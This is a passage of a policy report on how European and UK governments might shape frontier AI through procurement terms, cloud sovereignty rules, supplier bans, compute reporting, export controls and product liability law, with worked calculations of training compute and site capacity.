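Few councils or hospitals have lawyers who could write an AI contract from scratch. A group of public buyers and lawyers supported by the Commission therefore published model clauses, which it updated in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems under the AI Act, and a lighter one is for other systems. The full version includes terms on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Buyers have to add their own terms on matters such as price and payment.

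The clauses are voluntary and are designed for AI systems, not the general-purpose models underneath them. In the NHS trust's case, similar clauses could oblige the software company to document its assistant and let a nurse override it. They would be less clear about whether the model's developer had to reveal a failed safety test. Buyers of frontier AI would need additional terms, most usefully on changes to the model, incidents elsewhere involving the same model, and independent evaluation results.

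### What trade law rules out

The UK, the EU and the United States all belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. For contracts that the agreement covers, each must treat the others' suppliers no less favourably than its own. The agreement allows buyers to require independent test results from every bidder as long as they apply the rule equally, but reserving contracts for European models would generally breach the agreement.

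The agreement has exceptions for purchases that are indispensable for national security and for measures necessary to protect public order or safety. China has not joined, so European buyers have much more freedom to exclude Chinese developers than to exclude American ones. The proposed Public Procurement Act would preserve this difference. Public buyers could favour European suppliers, but foreign suppliers protected by an international agreement would keep their access unless their home country failed to reciprocate.

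### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would go further in directing what public bodies buy. It mainly addresses Europe's dependence on three non-EU companies that control more than 70% of the European cloud market. The Commission fears that a foreign government could read Europeans' data or have their services cut off.

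The proposal would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) sets out what each demands:

| Level | Main requirements for the cloud provider |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU |
| 2 | Also keep operating staff in the EU, obtain a security certificate and, if foreign-controlled, protect customers from foreign access to data and foreign trade controls |
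| 3 | Be under EU ownership and control, unless the Commission has approved the provider's home country |
| 4 | Be under EU control without exception, and have effective control over all software components |

Level 1 would be the minimum for almost every public body. Governments would have a year to identify activities that help preserve public order, such as policing or running hospitals, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. If an activity needed a different provider, the public body would have at most 12 months to switch. The reference to public order looks like an attempt to fit the exception in the trade agreement. But the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several stakeholders, most from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

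These levels apply to cloud services, not directly to AI models, but they would still affect frontier developers. A hospital that needed level 3 could not use a model available only on an American company's cloud unless the Commission had approved the United States. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* adds that an approved country must not prevent its cloud providers from supplying cutting-edge technologies. The United States would have some difficulty showing that it met this condition, because it restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

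For AI systems themselves, the proposal relies on award criteria. Buyers of innovative systems would have to give credit for "Union added value", such as using software or hardware made in the EU. The criteria must not be decisive, and the preamble suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a Belgian law firm's analysis, objects that even this weighting can decide a close contest. The arithmetic supports this objection, since an American bidder that scored 95 on everything else and 4 for added value would lose by one point to a European bidder that scored 85 and 15.

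As drafted, these criteria do not reward safety. A European model with poor safeguards could earn all 15 points, and a well-tested American one might earn almost none. Buyers may add their own safety criteria, but the proposal does not require them to.

The effect on dependence may also be modest. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, the Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need level 4. Buyers could also disregard the levels if no suitable service existed or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Eubelius notes that the proposal does not define "disproportionate". *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) concludes that the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help an open European alternative grow.

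The proposal is not yet law, and the target for final adoption is late 2027, according to Mondaq. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November. They want accredited auditors to assess providers, because they fear that companies would otherwise shop around for a favourable label. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) gives provisional dates of mid-March 2027 for the committee vote and April for the vote of the full Parliament.

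### Banning a supplier from other people's contracts

In August 2026, the UK government proposed "vendor-related directions" that would reach beyond its own purchases to the suppliers of water companies and private data centres. According to a UK government memorandum, 64 amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill serve this purpose.

*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) explains that the proposed powers are modelled on the law ministers used to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, from Britain's 5G networks. Ministers could order a company to stop buying a product, restrict its use or remove it. The powers would cover energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure, and ministers could extend them by regulation to other providers of essential goods or services.

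The main difference from the Huawei law is secrecy. Ministers would have to publish the name of the company that received an order, subject to security and commercial exceptions, but not the name of the supplier. They would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order, and they could cite national security as a reason not to consult it. Parliament would receive annual totals.

Secrecy makes less sense for a flaw in an AI model than for hardware that a hostile state might use for spying, where there are good reasons not to reveal what the government knows. If ministers secretly told one water company to stop using a model because attackers could take control of it, schools and small businesses would keep using it, and a developer that did not know about the order could not repair the flaw.

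The power is also easier to apply to some developers than others. The government's stated concern is suppliers with ties to hostile states, which could describe a Chinese developer but not an American one with weak safeguards. Ministers might still be able to restrict a company's use of a Chinese open-weight model it had downloaded for free, since the memorandum describes a power over the use of a "good, service or facility". But lawyers could argue about whether a free download has a "vendor".

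Ministers also want to influence contracts before anyone signs them. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, describes a scheme in which companies could refer a supplier for a risk assessment. Lord Holmes, quoted by Mondaq, warned that ministers could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance. Clearance might catch a risky supplier early, but the Cabinet Office would need enough technical staff to avoid delaying routine purchases.

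Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November. The EU is working on a similar power. An Austrian Ministry of Justice document shows that the revised Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026, includes grounds for excluding high-risk suppliers from public contracts.

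### What the memoranda promise

The UK government has also made agreements with developers that are not purchases. It signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. It also signed one with Cohere, a Canadian developer.

The UK government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are mostly promises to cooperate. Anthropic and the government agreed to explore how Claude models could improve public services, and to work with AISI on security risks. OpenAI agreed to share technical information with AISI and to explore investing in British infrastructure, while the government agreed to look for ways to use OpenAI's models in areas such as justice and education. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools and planned an automated laboratory in the UK. Google Cloud had separately offered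 to help train up to 100,000 public servants.

None of the memoranda is legally binding, and the one with OpenAI leaves future procurement decisions open. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, ministers could cite the company's memorandum in a complaint but could not enforce it.

The memoranda may still be worth having, because they give officials regular contact with developers and took little time to agree. But ministers may become attached to the investment and the announcements. A department that has publicly named a developer as its partner will find it harder to exclude that developer from a tender, or to argue in Cabinet for regulating it.

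Ministers could turn some of these promises into obligations by putting them in purchase contracts. If a department bought Claude, for example, the contract could require Anthropic to give AISI each new version before the department's staff received it. This would guarantee AISI earlier access only to versions the department was going to use, so it would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 unless the department had been buying that model.

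### When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed

The best-documented dispute between a state customer and a frontier developer took place in the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

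Neither side gave way. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them up to six months to do so. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors as well as the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the first rulings were mixed.

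The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and a European government would usually want more safeguards, but the bargaining problem is similar. Anthropic was willing to lose the contract, and the Pentagon's strongest threat, the designation, depended on legal authority rather than spending. The UK's proposed vendor directions would give ministers a comparable threat, but using it merely to win a commercial argument would expose them to legal challenge.

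Competition helped the Pentagon because another developer was ready to take the work, and it could help European buyers too. If one leading developer agrees to admit independent evaluators, a government can make this a condition of purchase for all developers and still have a supplier. If all of them refuse, the government has to drop the condition or do without the best models.

### How much is the custom worth?

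The table gives a rough idea of governments' bargaining power. It compares a few known purchasing figures with the developer's annual revenue at about the same time, on the generous assumption that the government spent all the money in one year.

| Contract or proposal | Value | Developer's annual revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud and the UK Ministry of Defence, 2025 | £400 million | More than €300 billion (Alphabet) | About 0.15% |
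| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025 | Up to $200 million | About $14 billion in early 2026 | About 1.4% |
| ChatGPT Plus for everyone in Britain, discussed in 2025 but not agreed | Up to £2 billion | About $20 billion at the end of 2025 (OpenAI) | About 13% |

The Alphabet figure follows from Christoph's calculation that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are annualised, and both companies have grown quickly since, so the same sums would now be smaller shares of their revenue. Only the ChatGPT idea, which The Guardian reported in August 2025, would have made Britain an important customer, and it would have meant buying for the whole population.

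Joint purchasing could increase the sums involved. Under the Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission could buy cloud services, software and AI systems on behalf of national authorities. The Commission expects to need about €6 million a year in fees to run this service, at an average fee of 2% of what the authorities spend. That implies purchases of roughly €300 million a year, divided among many suppliers. The total is about 0.1% of Alphabet's revenue.

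Public spending on frontier models could be much higher than this. If 1% of the €600 billion spent each year under EU procurement rules went on these models, developers would compete for €6 billion a year. But the EU has about 250,000 public authorities, so each would spend an average of €24,000, and no developer will rewrite its safety procedures for a customer of that size.

Governments probably have more influence over developers than their spending suggests, because developers want public customers for reasons besides revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to American federal agencies for $1. They presumably hoped that officials would come to rely on the products and that private customers would find a government's choice reassuring. If a government publicly refused to buy a product on safety grounds, the developer could therefore lose more than the contract's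 revenue. But such offers also weaken a government's position over time, because staff who have built their work around one assistant will resist giving it up.

### Who checks that the supplier complies?

The strongest argument for purchasing is speed. British ministers could tell departments to include an incident-reporting clause within weeks, whereas the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's bill would realistically take until 2028. A clause is also easy to change, and a developer that dislikes it can decline to bid instead of going to court. Losing bidders sometimes sue, but a condition that applies to everyone and clearly relates to the product should be fairly easy to defend.

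Enforcement is the weakest part. A buyer has to notice a breach, prove it and then decide whether to punish a supplier whose product its staff use every day. The NHS trust could end its contract if the software company reported an incident three weeks late, but it would then have to find another way to write its discharge letters, so it will often accept an apology instead.

Public buyers have not kept good track of the AI they use. The Commons Public Accounts Committee found that by January 2025 government bodies had published only 33 records in the official register of algorithmic tools. The Procurement Act requires buyers to set performance indicators and report on them each year only if a contract is worth more than £5 million, so a council that spent £200,000 on an AI assistant would not have to publish anything about its performance, even if 100 other councils used the same model.

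Small suppliers may also find long lists of conditions harder to meet than large ones do. If every buyer added 40 pages of safety terms, a ten-person company would not have the lawyers that Microsoft has to deal with them. The Cloud and AI Development Act would have governments aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchasing to innovative small and medium-sized firms. But the Commission left out a support scheme for smaller firms that had been part of its preferred plan, according to a review by the Parliament's researchers that Mondaq summarises.

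Governments would probably get more from a few conditions that every department used than from ambitious contracts negotiated one at a time. Notice of incidents, notice of model changes and a copy of any independent evaluation would be easy for a developer to provide, so it would have less reason to refuse. A central team could then check compliance once for every hospital and council using the model. If the team found a serious breach, each buyer could consider it in its next tender, so the developer would risk losing far more than one hospital's business.

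## Can Europe oversee the computing power behind frontier AI?

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, so most frontier training takes place at sites that European inspectors cannot enter. European governments could still learn much more about the sites on their own territory, and a Dutch company makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. The possible tools range from energy reporting, which the EU already requires, to chips that report their own location and use, which are mostly years away.

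### Why computing power?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for this kind of oversight. The paper, which has 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, compared computing power ("compute") with the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model, but making another chip requires a factory.

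"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) argues that compute has four properties that help a regulator. It is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and hours. And a few companies control key steps in chipmaking, so a rule that binds them affects everyone who needs their products.

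Governments could use these properties to see who is building powerful models, to steer computing towards useful work, or to stop a project that breaks the rules. The authors disagreed about which of these uses would be wise, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

Parts of the argument have become stronger since 2024. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The largest sites are also easier to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 its researchers were using satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But newer chips do the same work with far less electricity, and developers have learned to spread one training run over several sites.

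### How much computing does a frontier model take?

Suppose the Californian developer from the earlier examples wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the AI Act's threshold, in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training:

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320,000 chips

At 1.4 kW for each chip and its share of the supporting equipment, the run would need about 450 MW.

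Those chips are now old. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) describes a site under construction in the Norwegian Arctic that should provide as much compute as 265,000 H100s on 92 MW. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026) reports that the site will get more than 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If those chips supply all of the projected compute, each provides as much as nearly nine H100s. The developer would then need about 36,000 chips and 110 MW, or roughly 130 to 160 MW with cooling. SWI Compute (2026) plans a British site with about 7,000 Rubin chips on 30 MW, and that ratio of power to chips gives a similar total.

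The saving may be somewhat smaller in practice, because Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. A developer that used more precise arithmetic for part of the training would need more chips.

The table shows how long some of the larger European sites would take to complete the same run if they did nothing else. The first row shows the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. The figures for Sines come from Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026), and those for southern Norway from its *CoreWeave Norway* (2026).

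| Site | Status | Compute, in H100s | Power for computing | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Running | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 20 days |
| CoreWeave, southern Norway | Running | 51,000 | 42 MW | 19 months |
| Sines, Portugal | Running | 32,000 | 33 MW | 2.5 years |
| Narvik, Norway | Projected for the end of 2026 | 265,000 | 92 MW | 109 days |
| Sines, Portugal | Projected for the third quarter of 2027 | 472,000 | 233 MW | 61 days |

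Both projected dates look early. Builders are due to finish at Narvik in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). Nscale, which owns the chips at Sines, expects to start installing the new chips there in late 2027 (Nscale, 2026).

The two European sites in the table that are already running are small by American standards, and neither could train such a model before it was out of date. But each could take less than ten days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the training compute above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so European sites are already relevant to the law.

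### Could energy reports show who is training what?

The EU already has a register of data centres, which it created for environmental reasons. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a supplementary 2024 regulation, operators must report to a European database by 15 May each year if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres* lists the site's name, location, owner, operator and type among the required information.

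At Narvik's level of efficiency, 500 kW would power the equivalent of about 1,400 H100s, so no single site capable of frontier training could plausibly fall below the reporting threshold. But the reports cover energy and water, not which AI chips a site holds or who uses them, so a site that trained a dangerous model could file much the same report as one that streamed films. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, data centres serving only defence and civil protection are exempt.

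The Commission is developing the scheme further, but still for environmental purposes. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) describes public labels that will grade each site's efficiency from A to G. The first labels are expected by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). The Commission is also consulting on minimum standards until 14 December 2026.

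Adding three questions to the form would make it much more useful for AI oversight: how many AI chips of each type the site has, which customers use more than a set amount of computing, and whether the operator expects a large training run that year. A small number of inspectors could check the answers. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) counts 101 publicly known AI computing projects in Europe, and the ten largest account for more than half of the planned capacity.

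However, an energy law is a poor basis for asking what a customer is training. It would be safer for the EU to put these questions in a law about AI, probably under the same internal market article as the AI Act. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would at least let Ofcom know who runs the larger data centres, but not what their customers train.

Companies will object that the answers are commercially sensitive, and they have won this argument before. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope persuaded the Commission to keep information on individual sites confidential. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, both had proposed identical wording, which the Commission copied into the regulation, and the clause applies even to requests under EU transparency law. The Journal found that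 the public gets only national totals.

A regulator can receive information that is kept from the public. The Commission already receives the site reports, and the AI Office already handles Model Reports that contain more sensitive information. A developer has a good reason to hide how much computing it will use for its next model, because a rival could infer its plans. It has less reason to hide a building's size and power supply, which Epoch AI can estimate from a satellite image. The law could keep planned computing use confidential while making the size and power supply of buildings public.

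### Should cloud companies check their customers?

A developer can rent chips instead of buying them, so a register of buildings and owners may not reveal who is training a model. Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must, could fill this gap. Sanctions law already stops European cloud companies from serving certain people and organisations, but neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a general duty to identify customers who rent large amounts of AI computing or to report what they train.

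The United States introduced something similar on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them in countries such as Malaysia. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s.

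The rule makes customer checks a condition of getting chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and if the data centre will not provide enough information, the seller must resolve that before going ahead. The rule can also cover chips a data centre has already installed if it starts serving a restricted customer.

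European data centre operators that use American chips therefore already have to know a good deal about their customers, but they collect this information to meet US requirements. The EU could require these operators to give relevant records to the AI Office, which would add little cost.

Europe would need a different test, though, because the American rule depends on where the customer or its parent company is based, which does not show whether a Californian or French developer is training a dangerous model. Its limit is also too low for this purpose. A customer with 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 85 Rubin chips now provide the same capacity, so the AI Office would receive reports about many ordinary businesses. With 7,500 H100s, a customer could reach 10^25 FLOP in 39 days. A limit near that level would produce fewer reports and still catch most serious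 attempts.

The American rule also shows why a government should legislate clearly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. A cloud company could use that history to challenge the new rule in court. If the EU wanted customer checks, it would do better to require them in new legislation than to stretch an existing regulation.

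Customer checks would not cover developers that train models on their own chips, as Google and Meta do in their data centres, because the checks apply only to outside customers. For these companies, the AI Office would have to rely on the AI Act's notification duty or on the data centre reports.

### What can export controls do?

Europe's strongest position in the supply chain comes from ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML also makes older deep ultraviolet machines that can produce fairly advanced chips with more effort.

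Under the EU's dual-use regulation of 2021, companies need a licence from a national authority to export goods on the EU's list of items with both civilian and military uses. Article 9 also lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and Article 10 allows other member states to apply that control to their own exporters.

The Netherlands has used this freedom to withhold licences for EUV exports to China since 2019 and, since 2023, to require licences for some advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The United States then tightened its own equipment rules, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese controls (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Britain controls exports under the Export Control Act 2002 and added some semiconductor technologies to its control list in 2024. It has no equivalent of ASML, so its controls mostly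 affect specialised parts and knowledge.

These controls seem to have slowed China down. Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of world AI capacity at about 11% measured by power but only about 5% measured in H100s, because Chinese chips are less efficient. American restrictions on the chips themselves must explain part of this gap, and the two effects are hard to separate.

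Export controls are much less useful for making a developer behave safely. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers such as TSMC rather than to AI developers, so the Dutch government cannot withhold them from a single careless developer. Refusing TSMC a machine would eventually reduce the supply of chips for everyone, including European hospitals and universities, and would not affect the chips that developers already have.

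### Conditions on publicly funded computing

A government that pays for a supercomputer can decide who uses it and on what terms. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, participating countries and industry, runs a network of public supercomputers. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes 19 planned "AI Factories" for researchers, start-ups and smaller companies, each with the computing power of up to 25,000 H100 chips.

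A user with sole use of an AI Factory of that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days. In practice many users share each machine, so such a run would be unusual and easy for the operator to notice. Britain's AI Research Resource is smaller. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of roughly H100 class and would take about 53 days to reach the same total.

The proposed "gigafactories" would bring public funding much closer to frontier AI. Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU* describes the April 2025 plan for up to five sites to support frontier models, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. Xinhua reported that the number of sites had grown to seven by November 2026. Training time would depend heavily on the type of chip. A site with 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to train the 10^27 FLOP model, but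 one with 100,000 Rubin chips might take about a month.

The published plan already sets conditions for these sites on energy and water efficiency. It would be reasonable to add some on safety:

- Anyone who plans to use more than 10^24 FLOP must tell the operator in advance what the model is for.
- A developer that expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP must share its evaluation results with the AI Office before release.
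- The operator must keep records of large jobs for several years and be able to suspend one.

The operator would see computing use directly, so it would not have to rely on the developer's estimate. The conditions would also need no new regulator. But a company with its own money can go elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, while the public fund behind the gigafactories is €20 billion, spread over several years.

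Private investors will also provide much of the gigafactories' funding, and they may resist terms that make a site less attractive to customers. Public funders have the most influence before they sign the funding agreement. Once a site is built, investors can reasonably object to new conditions that reduce their income.

### Can the chips report for themselves?

Officials could rely less on companies' reports if the chips could provide reliable evidence. The simplest thing to check is a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Frankfurt gets the reply within ten milliseconds of sending the request, the chip must be within 1,000 km and cannot be in China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a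 busy network can cause the same delay.

Location checks could reveal smuggling, but not what a chip is doing. To show that, the chip would have to measure its own use, and the developer would have to prove that the record matched the declared training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones international treaties would need most are the least mature. It estimates 18 months to four years of research, then four more years for the chips to spread. Counting from April 2026, that means late 2031 at the earliest and possibly 2034.

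Europe could require such features in chips sold in the EU, much as it sets cybersecurity requirements for connected products. But American companies design most of the leading chips, and a feature that lets a European regulator inspect a chip might also let the US government inspect or even disable it. European buyers would have good reason to distrust the feature unless independent engineers could examine it. For now, ordinary inspections and a register of serial numbers would be less elegant but much quicker to introduce.

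### If most training happens elsewhere

The biggest objection to European compute oversight is that Europe has little computing power to oversee. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of world AI computing at about 5%, or some 2 GW by the end of 2026. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* reports the same share for Europe and 80% for the United States. Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026) cites a report by the EU's envoy for industrial AI, which estimates that two American sites will soon have more AI capacity than all of Europe.

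Even these figures overstate what the EU can regulate, because they include Norway and the UK, which are not members. Norway usually adopts EU market rules through the European Economic Area, but only after a separate decision to include them.

Europe could try to increase its share of computing power. The envoy's report proposes 15% by 2030, according to Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. A group that includes former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants the same share and would use €100 billion of European money to attract €1.5 trillion from private investors (Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026)). But other regions are building too. Europe 2031 forecasts that European capacity will grow roughly tenfold by 2031, to almost 21 GW, but still be only slightly above 5% of the total. An oversight scheme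 should therefore assume that most training will remain abroad.

Such a scheme could still help with the foreign runs. The Commission can ask a provider for its estimate of training compute and compare it with what outsiders know about the provider's data centres. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, but had sole use of a site equivalent to 500,000 H100s for two months. That site could have supplied about 10^27 FLOP, so the AI Office would have good grounds to ask what else the site was used for. The site's capacity sets only an upper limit on the compute used for the declared model, since a site may run many jobs at once. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to expose a hundredfold discrepancy, but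 not a small one.

European sites also run models that developers trained elsewhere. Nscale says its Portuguese chips will support Microsoft's European customers. If a model became dangerous, officials who already knew which European buildings were running it could act faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the location of chips does not determine who uses them. Officials would therefore need customer records as well as a list of buildings.

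Finally, reporting would make it harder for developers to avoid American rules by training in Europe. If the United States tightened its controls on training, a developer might look for computing capacity in Portugal or France. Without customer checks, European authorities might not find out until the model was on sale.

Some governments will worry that reporting would drive investment away. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a British data centre project, citing the regulatory environment and energy prices. But according to ITPro, Google was reported to be taking over the capacity, which suggests that demand was still strong. A yearly form also costs little compared with electricity, which Epoch AI puts at 4 to 5 cents a unit in Narvik and up to 10 cents in other parts of Europe.

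### Smaller sites and cheaper models

A developer could try to avoid oversight by spreading its training across many small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that this is becoming feasible and that rules based only on large clusters are vulnerable to it. He recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their computing speed, tracking chips, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers.

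The AI Act's threshold counts all the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so splitting up the hardware would not remove a company's duty, though it might hide a breach. A company with thousands of staff, billions in chip purchases and customers in Europe would also struggle to keep the arrangement secret. The American rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing work, and the EU could do the same in any reporting duty.

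Many developers will spread training across sites for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of electricity in one place. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Those campuses are large and easy to see, so officials mainly need to count them together.

More efficient training is a harder problem to answer. Sastry and colleagues listed progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of their own proposal. In the worked example, better hardware alone cut the power needed for the same run from about 450 MW to at most 160 MW, so a rule that covered only sites above 200 MW would no longer have applied. Thresholds in FLOP do not have this problem, but better algorithms weaken them too. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take less than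 10^25 after seven years.

Supporters can reply that the first developer to reach a new ability usually needs the most compute. Overseeing the largest runs would give governments some warning before cheaper copies appeared, and time to repair hospital networks or restrict access to dangerous materials. This is a good reason to watch large runs, but only if governments use the delay.

Overseeing computing power helps much less with specialised models that are cheap to train. A small model trained on biological data might help someone design a dangerous virus, yet use too little computing power to attract attention. Sastry and colleagues accept that such models need other approaches. Lowering the compute threshold far enough to catch them would bring thousands of harmless research projects under supervision, so a government would do better to regulate the biological data and the companies that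 make DNA to order.

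## Do liability, platform and data protection law reach frontier developers?

Laws on defective products, online platforms and personal data all create duties for frontier developers, although none was written for frontier AI. They mostly apply once a product is in use, so much of what happens during training falls outside them. The advantage of liability law over the other instruments is that an injured person can go to court without waiting for a regulator to act.

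### Software becomes a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

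Software counts as a product under the directive. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is liable too. A frontier model inside another company's software would probably be a component, so a victim could sue the model's developer as well as the software company. Each can be liable for the whole sum, so the victim can still claim it all if one of them goes bankrupt. A developer can't limit its liability to victims in its terms of service, and member states can't cap that liability.

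A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Few victims could prove this about a frontier model unaided, so a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breached mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of damage.
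- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about safety rules might give the AI Act some force in private lawsuits. If a developer skipped the evaluations that Article 55 requires, a victim could argue that the court should presume its model defective. The developer would reply that Article 55 concerns risks to society and is not a product safety rule, and it is still an open question which argument is right.

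A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so showing that the developer itself did not foresee the defect is not enough. The defence would be weak if outside researchers had already published the same failure in a similar model. Finland will not allow the defence at all, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

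Member states must pass laws implementing the directive by 9 December. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished and twelve that had drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. They would have to persuade a court to interpret the old national law generously, or sue the state for being late.

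Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*).

### Britain's older law

Great Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old rules. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, concluded that the Act's strict liability typically covers AI only inside a tangible product (SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026)). A faulty model could therefore lead to strict liability in a surgical robot, but probably not in a web browser. This conclusion does not bind the courts, though they are likely to take it seriously.

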